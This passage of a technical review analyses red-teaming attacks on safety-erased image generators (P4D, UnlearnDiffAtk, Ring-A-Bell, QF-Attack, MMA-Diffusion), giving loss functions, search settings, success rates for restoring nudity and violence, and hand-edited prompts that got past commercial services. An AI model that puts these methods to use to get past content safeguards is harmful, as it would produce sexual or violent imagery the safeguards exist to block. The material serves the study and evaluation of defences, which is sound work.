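The new token may be no better than the old one, because the gradient is only informative close to "apple". Programs based on PEZ therefore tend to keep the best prompt seen so far. For example, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) ran PEZ for 3,000 steps and returned the highest-scoring hard prompt from any step.

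Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find prompts that describe a given picture. Their loss was one minus the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the picture, so the search didn't need to run the image generator. They then generated images from the prompts with Stable Diffusion 2, which uses the same text encoder as the CLIP model in their search, and measured the images' similarity to the originals with a larger CLIP model. On pictures from the web, hard prompts of eight tokens scored 0.697 and soft prompts of the same length scored 0.408. A soft prompt can reach parts of the embedding space where no real text lies, and a vector there that gives a high CLIP similarity may be of little use for generating the image. Longer hard prompts also reduced the loss without always improving the images, and 16 tokens worked best.

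Wen and colleagues also found that PEZ could work around a list of banned words, even as the list grew. They suspected that only detectors that examine features of the content, rather than its words, could solve the problem.

### P4D: matching an unprotected model

P4D replaces the CLIP score with the noise predictions of two image models. Suppose a developer has erased golf balls with ESD and wants to test the result with the prompt "a golf ball on wet grass". The unprotected model first draws the picture. P4D encodes it as a latent and adds noise up to a randomly chosen step $t$, which gives $z_t$. The unprotected model, with weights $\theta^*$, then predicts the noise from the original prompt $c$, and the protected model, with weights $\theta$, predicts it from the trial prompt $c'$. The loss is the squared difference:

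$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2.$$

At a point where the unprotected model predicts 0.5 for "golf ball", the ESD model might predict −0.1 for the same words. That point adds $(0.5+0.1)^2=0.36$ to the loss. If other tokens raise the ESD model's prediction to 0.4, the point adds only 0.01. Two models that make the same predictions from the same noisy latent at every step should produce nearly the same picture, so the golf ball ought to return.

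P4D updates the trial prompt as PEZ does, computing the gradient at the real tokens and applying the step to the soft prompt. It runs for 3,000 steps. Every 50 steps, it generates an image from the current hard prompt and compares it with the reference. At the end, it keeps the prompt whose image was most similar.

Chin and colleagues tested two variants. P4D-N discards the original prompt and optimises 16 new tokens, which start as random entries from the vocabulary. P4D-K keeps the original prompt and inserts one trainable token after every three of its tokens. In the golf ball example, new tokens would follow "ball" and "grass". The length of the resulting prompt depends on the length of the original, and a reader can still recognise the request.

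For the main tests, the team selected I2P prompts for which the unprotected model produced nudity and the protected one did not. This left 361 prompts for ESD and between 112 and 209 for the other safeguards. They generated three images for each altered prompt and counted a success if any showed nudity. People also checked the images the detector flagged. The table compares P4D with simpler changes to the same prompts and with soft prompts.

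| Prompt | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random tokens | 0.95% | 8.21% | 10.55% | 2.64% |
| Random tokens inserted | 14.13% | 22.94% | 23.12% | 18.24% |
| Original words shuffled | 11.36% | 27.74% | 21.96% | 11.44% |
| Soft, 16 vectors | 13.32% | 25.00% | 33.33% | 20.13% |
| Soft, vectors inserted | 27.68% | 33.55% | 30.39% | 21.79% |
| P4D-N | 50.65% | 25.67% | 34.03% | 25.44% |
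| P4D-K | 47.19% | 38.69% | 37.84% | 20.36% |
| P4D-N or P4D-K | 66.58% | 52.66% | 55.29% | 40.98% |

Optimisation clearly helped against ESD. Sixteen optimised tokens worked for half of the prompts, while sixteen random ones almost never worked. Against the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD-Max), P4D-N succeeded 25.67% of the time, slightly less often than shuffling the words of the original prompt. The safeguard was evidently so sensitive to wording that arbitrary changes often got past it, so P4D-N's result doesn't show that its search worked. P4D-K did better against SLD-Max, at 38.69%, but random insertions alone reached 22.94%.

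Some of P4D's advantage may also come from having more tries. Over 3,000 steps, P4D generates 60 trial images and keeps the best prompt, whereas the random and shuffled prompts apparently weren't selected this way.

In the bottom row, each prompt gets two chances, which raises the rate even if neither variant is any better. For ESD, both variants succeeded on about 31% of all prompts. If they had succeeded independently, the combined rate would have been 74%. Chin and colleagues found no best number of tokens either. When they tried 8, 16 and 32 tokens with P4D-N, at least one length succeeded against ESD for 77.91% of the prompts. They recommend that developers test several lengths and combine the results.

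Hard prompts beat soft prompts in 11 of the study's 14 comparisons, which covered seven combinations of concept and safeguard and both ways of adding tokens. This is surprising because every hard prompt corresponds to a possible soft prompt, so a perfect search over soft prompts could never do worse. The likely explanation, suggested by Wen and colleagues' experiment, is that free vectors fit the loss in ways that do not carry over to a finished image. Projection restricts the search to vectors used in the text encoder's training, which makes the search less flexible but may prevent this kind of overfitting.

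P4D also worked on harmless objects, though its results varied more. Against ESD models with cars or French horns erased, P4D-N succeeded for 40.42% of car prompts and 62.62% of French horn prompts. P4D-K succeeded for 34.87% and 29.50%, slightly less than soft prompts with the same layout.

The prompts that P4D-N found against ESD usually worked from different starting noise as well. Chin and colleagues tried ten other random seeds for each prompt, and on average more than seven still gave an unsafe image. But they acknowledged that some of the prompts contained sensitive words associated with the target, which a word list might have caught.

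### Searching with the safeguard switched off

P4D succeeded more often against guidance-based safeguards when Chin and colleagues disabled the safeguard during the search and turned it back on to test the final prompts. P4D-N's success rate against SLD-Max rose from 25.67% to 40.98%, well above the rate for shuffled words. Against the strong setting, it rose from 34.03% to 50.25%. P4D-K's success rate rose only slightly against SLD-Max, from 38.69% to 39.11%, but increased from 20.36% to 32.46% against negative prompts.

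Chin and colleagues call the effect "information obfuscation", after a known problem in image classifier security. Some defences against altered images seem strong only because they scramble the gradients an attacker would use, and they fail once the attacker searches another way. An active safeguard similarly makes it harder for P4D to identify which tokens help, but it doesn't necessarily stop the prompts that P4D would otherwise have found. A developer who tests a guidance-based safeguard only while it is running may therefore overestimate its strength.

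Switching off Safe Latent Diffusion also makes the two models in P4D's loss identical. P4D then searches for other tokens that lead ordinary Stable Diffusion to the same noise prediction as the original prompt. An outsider could run that search on a public copy of the model without having the protected system. This shortcut isn't available for ESD, because the erasure is part of the weights.

### Moving the prompts to other models

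About 95% of the prompts that P4D-N found against ESD also got past SLD-Max, 97% got past SLD-Strong and 62% got past the negative prompt. Only 17.78% of the prompts found against SLD-Max worked on ESD. ESD was thus hard to attack with prompts made for other targets, even though P4D had its highest success rates against it. This again suggests that fitting prompts to a particular model matters.

In early 2024, Chin and colleagues tried the P4D-K prompts that had defeated all four safeguards on three other image generators. The success rates were 8.77% for DALL·E 3, 30.70% for Midjourney and 56.14% for SDXL. They list SDXL with the closed models, but its weights are public. DALL·E 3 refused some of the prompts and left nudity out of most of the images it did produce.

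These rates are for prompts chosen because they had succeeded elsewhere. Chin and colleagues don't report results for the original or shuffled prompts on the same generators as a control, so some of the prompts might have worked without any optimised tokens. The results do show that, in 2024, a prompt fitted to Stable Diffusion could work on a system whose weights the attacker never had.

### UnlearnDiffAtk: one image and one model

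P4D has to run two image models during the search. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, which needs only one. Its argument starts from the fact that a diffusion model can also classify pictures. To decide whether a picture shows a golf ball or a tennis ball, one adds noise to it and has the model predict that noise twice, once with each caption. The caption that gives the smaller error fits better.

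Let $E(c)$ be the average error for a prompt $c$ on a target picture $x$:

$$E(c)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

The probability of a picture given a prompt is roughly proportional to $e^{-E(c)}$. If all candidate prompts are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the trial prompt $c'$ is the right label:

$$p(c'\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E(c')}}{e^{-E(c')}+\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{E(c')}\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}}.$$

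The sum runs over the alternative labels $c_j$. An attacker wants the erased model to treat $c'$ as the best description of a picture of the forbidden thing, and so tries to maximise this probability. The alternatives do not depend on $c'$, so their sum is a fixed positive number. The probability rises exactly when $E(c')$ falls, and the whole problem reduces to

$$\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

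Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula in more steps. They bound each term of the sum with Jensen's inequality, then show that the bound is exact when there are only two labels. Factoring out $e^{E(c')}$, as above, gives the formula for any fixed set of labels.

The formula is the textual inversion loss with real tokens in place of a free vector. It differs from P4D's loss in one term. P4D compares the protected model's prediction with the unprotected model's, while UnlearnDiffAtk compares it with the noise that the program added. If that noise was 0.55 at a point where the unprotected model predicts 0.5, the target is 0.55 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 0.5 for P4D. The added noise is known in advance, so UnlearnDiffAtk needs only the protected model and a target picture.

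The attack still needs a picture, which the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the original prompt in the main experiments. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 supplied the pictures instead, the success rate against ESD fell only slightly for nudity, from 76.05% to 73.94%, and stayed at 60% for churches. Zhang and colleagues also show successful examples with pictures from the internet. An attacker could therefore do without the original version of the protected model.

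UnlearnDiffAtk puts five new tokens before a prompt for a broad concept such as nudity, and three before a prompt for a style or an object. It runs 40 rounds of optimisation over 50 sampled noise levels. Zhang and colleagues describe the search as gradient descent followed by projection onto real text. In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) add that each position holds weights that sum to one over the whole vocabulary. The search shifts weight from one token to another, while PEZ moves a point through the embedding space.

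### Success rates and running times

Zhang and colleagues compared UnlearnDiffAtk with P4D on the same prompts. The table gives each attack's success rate against ESD, with 142 prompts for nudity and 50 for each of the other concepts. For Van Gogh, an attack succeeded if the style classifier's top prediction was Van Gogh.

| Erased concept | Original prompts | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
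| Nudity | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% |

UnlearnDiffAtk came out ahead in every row, but the margins are small. It led by nine prompts out of 142 for nudity and by one to four out of 50 for the other concepts. For violence and illegal activity, the two methods differed by no more than about two percentage points on every model tested, and P4D was sometimes better. Both did far better against Forget-Me-Not, where they restored the four objects for at least 96% of prompts. The original prompts had already succeeded there in 40% to 52% of cases, so this erasure was weak even without an attack.

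The difference in speed is clearer. On one A6000 GPU, UnlearnDiffAtk took an average of 26.29 minutes per prompt for broad concepts such as nudity, about a quarter less than P4D's 34.70. For art styles, the times were 38.87 and 50.79 minutes, and for objects 31.32 and 43.65. Chin and colleagues had reported 20 to 30 minutes per prompt for P4D on two A5000 GPUs. At the A6000 speeds, attacking all 142 nudity prompts on one GPU would take about 62 hours with UnlearnDiffAtk and 82 with P4D. Concept Inversion instead trains one vector per concept, which can then be reused in any number of prompts.

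Zhang and colleagues also attacked ESD by adding random text to the nudity prompts, allowing up to 40 tries per prompt to match UnlearnDiffAtk's 40 rounds of optimisation. The random additions raised the success rate from 20.42% of prompts to 57.75%, which is about two thirds of the improvement that UnlearnDiffAtk achieved. Optimisation added another 18 percentage points, but much of ESD's weakness was its sensitivity to almost any change in the prompt.

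They also report that an average of 14.01% of random seeds worked when the prompt stayed the same and only the starting noise changed. The chance that at least one of 40 seeds works must be at least as high and could be much higher, so the two random controls are not comparable. An operator who lets users regenerate an image many times would need to know the chance that at least one seed works.

The placement and number of tokens had a modest effect on UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate. The rate was highest with the tokens in front of the prompt (76.05%) and lowest with them at the end (66.90%). It stayed between 71% and 76% across the token counts that Zhang and colleagues tried.

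Prompts made for ESD also worked on another erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the Forget-Me-Not model, in 82% of cases. The rate fell to 39% when Forget-Me-Not was applied to Stable Diffusion 2.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to Stability AI's use of filtered images to train version 2.0. Version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, which could also lower the rate.

### The loss and the search

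A low success rate can mean that the model has lost the concept, or only that the search missed a prompt that works. Beerens and colleagues distinguished these cases by keeping P4D's loss and changing its search method. Their method, RECORD, starts from random tokens and improves them one position at a time. It uses gradients to shortlist tokens from the vocabulary, tries each in the prompt, and accepts the best only if it lowers the loss on a fixed set of noisy images.

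Against an ESD model with Van Gogh's style erased, RECORD succeeded in 64.0% of cases, P4D in 6.6% and UnlearnDiffAtk in 5.4%. For parachutes, the rates were 44.6%, 11.6% and 2.4%. The older methods sometimes did worse than no attack. For churches, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 4.8% of cases, while the unaltered prompts succeeded in 20.2%. Beerens and colleagues used a different image detector from the original studies, so their figures for the two older attacks do not replace the earlier ones. But they tested all three methods with the same detector, and the large gap between RECORD and P4D suggests that P4D's projected search misses many working prompts. RECORD also did slightly worse than the unaltered prompts for parachutes in a model edited with the erasure method ScissorHands, succeeding in only 2.0% of cases.

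Learned vectors offer another check on whether the concept is still in the model. Lu and colleagues tested models with optimised tokens from UnlearnDiffAtk and with vectors learned by textual inversion. Against an erasure method called RECE, the tokens restored the concept in 7.2% of images and the vectors in 58.2%, so a developer who had run only UnlearnDiffAtk would have thought the concept was nearly gone. Tokens did better on a model trained directly to make the concept less likely, succeeding in 6.5% of images compared with 0.6% for vectors. A failed textual inversion therefore does not rule out a successful typed prompt.

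Later studies still use both attacks as standard tests, though not always in their original form. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) runs P4D with UnlearnDiffAtk's settings, using three or five tokens and 40 rounds instead of 16 tokens and 3,000 steps. A low success rate for "P4D" in a recent paper may therefore come from a much shorter search than the one Chin and colleagues proposed.

*ReLAPSe* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes adversarial prompts. Once trained, the language model produces new prompts without a separate optimisation for each, and its success rates match or exceed those of P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. Access to the target model's weights does not guarantee a better result. Averaged over five erasure methods, the attack in *Erased but Exploitable*, which writes natural-language prompts without using those weights, succeeded for 97.8% of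 prompts, against 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

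## Ring-A-Bell: finding tokens with only a text encoder

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk adjust a prompt until the protected model's noise predictions fit a picture of the erased concept. An attacker without access to the protected model can't do this, but may still have its text encoder, because ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion leave Stable Diffusion's public encoder unchanged. Ring-A-Bell uses only that encoder for its search. It calculates the embedding a prompt would need to carry the forbidden concept, then looks for real tokens whose embedding is close to it.

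Hsu and colleagues began with the easier case, an attacker who has both the protected and the unprotected model. This attacker wants the protected model, given a trial prompt $c'$, to follow the same denoising paths as the unprotected model given the original prompt $c$. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, splits here into one term per denoising step. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution, and two Gaussians with the same variance differ only in their means, so the sum reduces to

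$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z_t}\left[\lVert \rho\,(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t))\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Here $\rho$ is a weighting factor, and $\theta^*$ and $\theta$ are again the weights of the unprotected and protected models. P4D's loss is one term of this sum, at a randomly chosen step. To minimise the sum, the attacker needs both sets of model weights, two models similar enough that their noise predictions are comparable, and many samples to estimate the averages. Hsu and colleagues therefore looked for an objective that depends only on the text encoder.

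### QF-Attack: changing a picture through CLIP

An earlier attack, QF-Attack, had already shown that the text encoder could be enough. In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) changed what Stable Diffusion drew by adding five characters to the end of a prompt. QF-Attack searches for the characters that most reduce the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the original and new prompts, without running the image generator. Zhuang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack that needed 10,000 queries to an image model for each prompt.

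This version changes the picture in an arbitrary way. To remove one chosen object and keep the rest, the team had ChatGPT write ten short scenes that all ended with the object, then deleted the object from each. Subtracting the embedding of each shortened sentence from that of the full one gives ten difference vectors $d_1,\dots,d_{10}$. QF-Attack keeps position $j$ of the embedding only if the differences mostly agree in sign there:

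$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sign}(d_{i,j})\right|>0.9\,n.$$

With $n=10$, all ten signs must agree, because nine against one sums to only 8. If the signs were random, a position would pass this test about once in 500 cases, so only one or two of the vector's 768 positions would pass by chance. The search then compares the two prompts only at the selected positions.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the targeted attack on 20 prompts with ten images each. They used CLIP to score how well the images matched the object the attack was meant to remove. The average score was 0.229 without an attack, 0.223 with five random characters and 0.186 with characters from a genetic search, which tried 20 candidates in each of 50 generations. In one example, a bicycle disappeared while the brick wall behind it stayed.

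QF-Attack was built to remove objects from a picture. It records which positions in the embedding an object affects but discards the direction and size of the effect, both of which an attacker needs to put an object back.

### Three steps from a concept to a prompt

Ring-A-Bell starts with $N$ pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair should mean the same thing except that one, $P_i^{+}$, contains the concept and the other, $P_i^{-}$, does not. If $f$ is the text encoder, the concept direction is the average difference between their embeddings:

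$$\hat{c}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{+})-f(P_i^{-})\right].$$

Averaging the differences removes much of what is peculiar to each sentence. Suppose context now slightly disturbs the vectors in the toy encoder with its garden and golf ball numbers, and three pairs give the differences (0.2, 0.9), (−0.1, 1.1) and (−0.1, 1.0). Their average is (0, 1), which is the golf ball with no garden. Averaging doesn't remove a disturbance that all the pairs share, so if every golf ball prompt also mentions grass and its partner doesn't, the direction will contain grass as well.

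Hsu and colleagues used 50 pairs for nudity and 30 for violence. ChatGPT wrote sentences containing the concept and then changed only the few words that expressed it. For Van Gogh's style, they only needed to have ChatGPT describe landscapes and add a phrase naming the style to one copy of each description.

The subtraction relies on a concept making roughly the same contribution to CLIP's embeddings of different sentences. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) supports this assumption. It found that CLIP's embedding of a composite concept is often close to a sum of vectors, one for each part, and that these vectors need not be the embeddings of actual words. The sum is only an approximation, as Zaazou and Thomas's measurements suggested. Ring-A-Bell can tolerate some error because its last step runs complete candidate prompts through the real encoder.

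Next, the program adds the concept direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt $P$, with a strength $\eta$ that the attacker chooses:

$$\tilde{P}=f(P)+\eta\,\hat{c}.$$

For "garden" at (1, 0) and $\eta=1$, the result is (1, 1), the point that stood for a golf ball in a garden. Hsu and colleagues call $\tilde{P}$ a soft prompt, but the soft prompts in P4D are inputs to the text encoder, while $\tilde{P}$ is a target for its output. Replacing the parts of $\tilde{P}$ with the nearest token embeddings would therefore make no sense, so the program has to search for an input that produces this output.

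The final step searches for that input among all sequences of $K$ real tokens. With $S$ as the vocabulary, the problem is

$$\min_{\hat{P}\in S^{K}}\lVert f(\hat{P})-\tilde{P}\rVert^2.$$

The target prompt $P$ supplies only its embedding, so none of its words has to survive in the result.

The strength $\eta$ affects which words survive. In the toy example with $\eta=1$, the squared distance to the target is 0.0125 for "garden tee dimple" at (1.1, 0.95) and 0.8 for "tee tee dimple" at (0.2, 1.4). With $\eta=3$, the target moves to (1, 3) and the squared distances become 4.21 and 3.2. The second prompt is now closer, so the search replaces "garden" with a second "tee", which strengthens the golf ball concept but loses the garden.

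The formula also doesn't penalize the concept's own name, and "garden golf ball" matches (1, 1) exactly. Ring-A-Bell's unedited prompts therefore often contain listed words.

### The genetic search

A vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens gives roughly $10^{75}$ sequences of 16 tokens, which is too many to try. Tokens are also discrete, so a search can't adjust them by small amounts. Ring-A-Bell therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which needs only a score for each candidate, not gradients.

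The program starts with 200 random sequences and scores each by its squared distance from $\tilde{P}$. It then creates new sequences by crossover and mutation. Crossover joins parts of two sequences, so the first word of "garden brick cloud" and the last two of "apple tee dimple" make "garden tee dimple". Mutation changes a token at random, which can introduce words that no sequence in the current population contains. Sequences closer to the target are more likely to survive into the next generation, and the cycle repeats 3,000 times.

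If the program scored all 200 sequences in every generation, it would make 600,000 evaluations per prompt. Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, arrived at a lower figure by counting only new sequences. With a crossover rate of 0.5 and a mutation rate of 0.25, they reckoned on 150 new sequences in each generation, which makes

$$200+150\times 3{,}000=450{,}200.$$

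They call these queries, but each one is a pass through the text encoder, and none goes to the image model under attack.

The search still takes a long time. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, the average total time across four protected models was 27.5 hours for Ring-A-Bell, 33 hours for UnlearnDiffAtk and 76.5 hours for P4D. But Ring-A-Bell's prompts don't depend on the protected model, so a tester checking several models can run the search once and reuse the results.

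### Results against eight models

Hsu and colleagues took 95 prompts for nudity and 250 for violence from I2P, choosing ones with a high recorded rate of inappropriate images. They generated one image per prompt, then used NudeNet to detect nudity and Q16 to detect violence. The table gives the share of prompts that produced the forbidden content with the safety checker switched off. The attack used 16-token prompts with $\eta=3$ for nudity and 77-token prompts with $\eta=5.5$ for violence.

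| Model | Nudity: original | Nudity: QF-Attack | Nudity: Ring-A-Bell | Violence: original | Violence: QF-Attack | Violence: Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 52.63% | 51.58% | 93.68% | 60.4% | 62% | 96.4% |
| ESD | 12.63% | 6.32% | 35.79% | 42.4% | 56% | 54% |
| SLD-Max | 2.11% | 9.47% | 42.11% | 16% | 14.8% | 19.2% |
| SLD-Strong | 12.63% | 13.68% | 61.05% | 20.8% | 24.2% | 50% |
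| SLD-Medium | 30.53% | 28.42% | 91.58% | 34% | 32.8% | 76.4% |
| Negative prompt | 4.21% | 5.26% | 34.74% | 28% | 24.8% | 80% |
| Ablating Concepts | 58.95% | 56.84% | 89.47% | 62% | 58.4% | 97.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.89% | 37.89% | 68.42% | 50.4% | 53.6% | 79.6% |

For nudity, Ring-A-Bell raised the number of successful prompts from 12 to 34 out of 95 against ESD, and from 2 to 40 against SLD-Max. An attacker without the protected model's weights can evidently revive much of what these safeguards suppress. Two other methods, Ablating Concepts and Forget-Me-Not, provided little protection to begin with. Ablating Concepts allowed slightly more nudity from the original prompts than the unprotected model did, and Hsu and colleagues say they included both methods only for completeness.

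In the top row, where the model has no safeguard, Ring-A-Bell still raised the rate for nudity from 52.63% to 93.68%. The optimised prompts must therefore call for the concept much more strongly than the originals, many of which only hint at it. This alone would raise the rate in a partly protected model. Because the comparison doesn't include prompts that simply name the concept, it is hard to tell how much of the increase in such a model comes from obscure associations that erasure missed and how much from a more direct request.

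On the violence prompts, SLD-Max's rate rose only from 16% to 19.2% (from 40 to 48 of 250 prompts), a difference that could be chance. Some of the images Q16 flagged may also have been harmless, since Schramowski and colleagues had reported a false alarm rate of around 9% for Q16 under the same setting. The nudity results show that SLD-Max was not resistant in general.

QF-Attack barely changed most of the rates, although it did slightly better than Ring-A-Bell with the violence prompts against ESD. It was a weak baseline here because it was designed to remove objects rather than add them, and it could append only five characters to a prompt. Hsu and colleagues adapted it by setting clothing or peacefulness as the thing to remove.

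Ring-A-Bell also reports how many prompts succeeded with at least one of three combinations of $K$ and $\eta$. Counting this way raised the success rate against ESD to 55.79% for nudity and 86% for violence, but the original prompts had only one attempt each. For violence, the three combinations had separately succeeded for 54%, 59.2% and 52% of prompts. Three independent attempts at those rates would succeed at least once for 91% of prompts, so the 86% is no more than expected from three attempts.

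For nudity, Stable Diffusion's safety checker alone reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's prompts from 93.68% to 30.53%, and that of the original prompts from 52.63% to 7.37%. It stopped 86% of the explicit images from the original prompts but only about two thirds of those from Ring-A-Bell. Adding ESD to the checker brought Ring-A-Bell's rate down to 9.47%, or nine prompts, compared with five for the originals. With three attempts per prompt, Ring-A-Bell's rate was 22.11%.

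The checker stores only sexual concepts, so it was much less effective against violence. Ring-A-Bell's attack success rate fell only from 96.4% to 82.8% on plain Stable Diffusion, and from 54% to 49.2% on ESD.

### Comparisons with P4D and SneakyPrompt

Hsu and colleagues also ran P4D-N on the same nudity prompts, again with 16 tokens. Against ESD, P4D succeeded for 21.05% of prompts and Ring-A-Bell for 35.79%. Against negative prompts, the rates were 2.11% and 34.74%. Surprisingly, the attack with access to the protected model did worse than the one without it. This may be because P4D is designed to reproduce the unprotected model's image for the original prompt, while Ring-A-Bell can strengthen the concept well beyond its level in that prompt.

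The ranking also depends on the detector. The P4D study used a NudeNet classifier that labels the whole picture and sometimes flags images that most people would consider safe. With this classifier, P4D's rate against ESD rose from 21.05% to 66.31%. Hsu and colleagues report that Ring-A-Bell still did better against three of five safeguards, but the figures behind that claim are unreliable. Ring-A-Bell's five rates under the lenient classifier are identical to its rates with three attempts under the strict detector, and the labels for the two detectors seem to be swapped.

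SneakyPrompt, a 2023 attack, uses reinforcement learning to replace sensitive words until a safety filter accepts the result. Against ESD it succeeded for only 12.63% of prompts, the same rate as the unaltered prompts. If erasure has already removed the concept from the image, the filter accepts the image at once, and SneakyPrompt counts this as a success and stops. An attack on a filter can therefore fail against an erased model without testing how well the erasure holds up.

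### Length, strength and the choice of pairs

Longer prompts did not always work better. The table gives Ring-A-Bell's success rates for different prompt lengths $K$, which the text encoder limits to 77 tokens.

| Tokens | Nudity, ESD | Nudity, SLD-Max | Violence, ESD | Violence, SLD-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.74% | 21.05% | – | – |
| 16 | 35.79% | 42.11% | 38.8% | 13.6% |
| 38 | 29.47% | 32.63% | 46.4% | 19.6% |
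| 77 | 20% | 23.16% | 54% | 19.2% |

More tokens allow a closer match to the target embedding, but they also make the search harder. There are about $10^{361}$ sequences of 77 tokens, and the genetic algorithm examines no more sequences than it does when $K=16$. This may be why the nudity results got worse beyond 16 tokens, though it doesn't explain why the violence results against ESD kept improving.

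The strength $\eta$ mattered less for nudity. For values from 2 to 3.5, success against ESD ranged from 24% to 32% with no clear trend. For violence, raising $\eta$ from 4 to 5.5 increased success against negative prompts from 66% to 80% and against SLD-Strong from 36.4% to 50%, while success against ESD was highest at 5. The right value also varied between concepts. Hsu and colleagues used 0.9 to bring back Van Gogh's style in three erased models and 3.5 to bring back cars in ESD. They show example pictures for these two harmless concepts but no success rates.

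An attacker who prepares prompts offline can't tune the settings on the target, but in these experiments a public model would have been a useful guide. The prompt lengths that worked best on plain Stable Diffusion, 16 tokens for nudity and 77 for violence, also worked best against ESD.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that more prompt pairs give a better concept direction. The nudity results partly support this. Going from 10 pairs to 50 raised success against SLD-Max from 24.21% to 42.11%, but 30 pairs did no better than 10 against ESD. For violence, success against ESD rose from 57.2% with 10 pairs to 66% with 20, then fell to 54% with 30.

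The success rate dropped because the first 20 pairs were all about blood, while the last 10 added firearms and robbery. Hsu and colleagues note that Q16 recognises blood easily, so a direction made only from blood produces images that count as successes more often. The broader direction may represent violence better and still score lower. Even ten pairs achieved a 90.53% success rate for nudity on plain Stable Diffusion, so writing the pairs is a small part of the work.

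Hsu and colleagues also replaced the genetic algorithm with PEZ, the gradient-based method that P4D adopted, and kept everything else the same. For violence, the genetic search did better on all eight models, for example by 54% to 32% against ESD. For nudity, the results were mixed. The genetic search did much better against ESD (35.79% to 11.58%), PEZ did much better against negative prompts (56.84% to 34.74%), and the two tied on plain Stable Diffusion. The attack therefore doesn't depend on a particular search method. Each rate comes from one image per prompt, and with 95 prompts a difference of a few percentage points means little.

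Other researchers now use Ring-A-Bell mainly to test defences. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ready-made sets of its prompts with 16, 38 and 77 tokens. *GRACE* (2026) compares it with an attack that searches for embeddings instead of text, and finds that the embedding attack revives erased concepts more strongly against several older methods. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* adapts the search itself to newer models and reports success rates of 58.08% on unprotected Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 28.43% on unprotected Flux.

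### Manual work on commercial services

The experiments on erased models needed no human help once the prompt pairs existed. Around September 2023, Hsu and colleagues also tried Ring-A-Bell prompts from those experiments on four commercial services: Midjourney, DALL·E 2, Runway's Gen-2 and a hosted version of Stable Diffusion XL. The first three blocked nearly all of the unedited nudity prompts, so the team changed the prompts by hand. The table gives the average number of tokens they had to change before a prompt produced the forbidden content.

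| Service | Tokens adapted, nudity | Tokens adapted, violence |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Midjourney | 36.75 | 5.25 |
| Gen-2 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (hosted) | 1.33 | 0 |

The optimised prompts for these tests were 16 tokens long. People adapted an average of 36.75 tokens, more than twice that length, so they must have added text or changed the same tokens repeatedly. Prompts for violence needed much less editing, except on DALL·E 2. OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 2 described checks on both prompts and images, and the company had also removed adult content from the training data.

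These numbers measure effort and don't give a success rate. They leave out the prompts that people abandoned, the time the editing took and how many attempts the services refused. They may also rest on very few prompts. All the averages end in quarters, halves or thirds, as they would with two to four prompts for each service, although larger samples could also produce this pattern.

The optimised tokens did contribute something in one example on DALL·E 2. Hsu and colleagues made the same kinds of manual changes to an original I2P prompt and to the Ring-A-Bell prompt derived from it. The edited original produced no forbidden content in five attempts, while the edited Ring-A-Bell prompt produced it in all five. A single example can't show how often the tokens would make this difference.

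Hsu and colleagues describe Ring-A-Bell as a tool that finds problematic prompts automatically and offline, ready for use on any model. That description fits their tests on open models with no text filter. On three of the four services, however, a person had to edit Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, submit them and see whether the service accepted them. This requires query access as well as the text encoder, and each new prompt adds manual work.

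## Gradient search with sensitive words blocked: MMA-Diffusion and the Jailbreaking Prompt Attack

Ring-A-Bell's prompts needed manual editing on commercial services partly because they often contained words that the services block. The toy encoder shows why the search returns these blocked words. Suppose the prompt is "garden", at (1, 0), with room for one more entry, and the target is a golf ball in a garden, at (1, 1). "Garden" alone has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with the target.

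| Added text | Sum | Cosine similarity with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| golf ball | (1, 1) | 1.000 |
| dimple | (1, 0.5) | 0.949 |
| tee | (1.1, 0.45) | 0.922 |

MMA-Diffusion and the Jailbreaking Prompt Attack (JPA) exclude sensitive words from the search vocabulary, and both search with gradients instead of Ring-A-Bell's genetic algorithm. For example, an unrestricted search returns "golf ball", and the keyword filter rejects the prompt. If the attacker removes "golf ball" from the vocabulary, the search returns "dimple", which the filter accepts.

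### MMA-Diffusion

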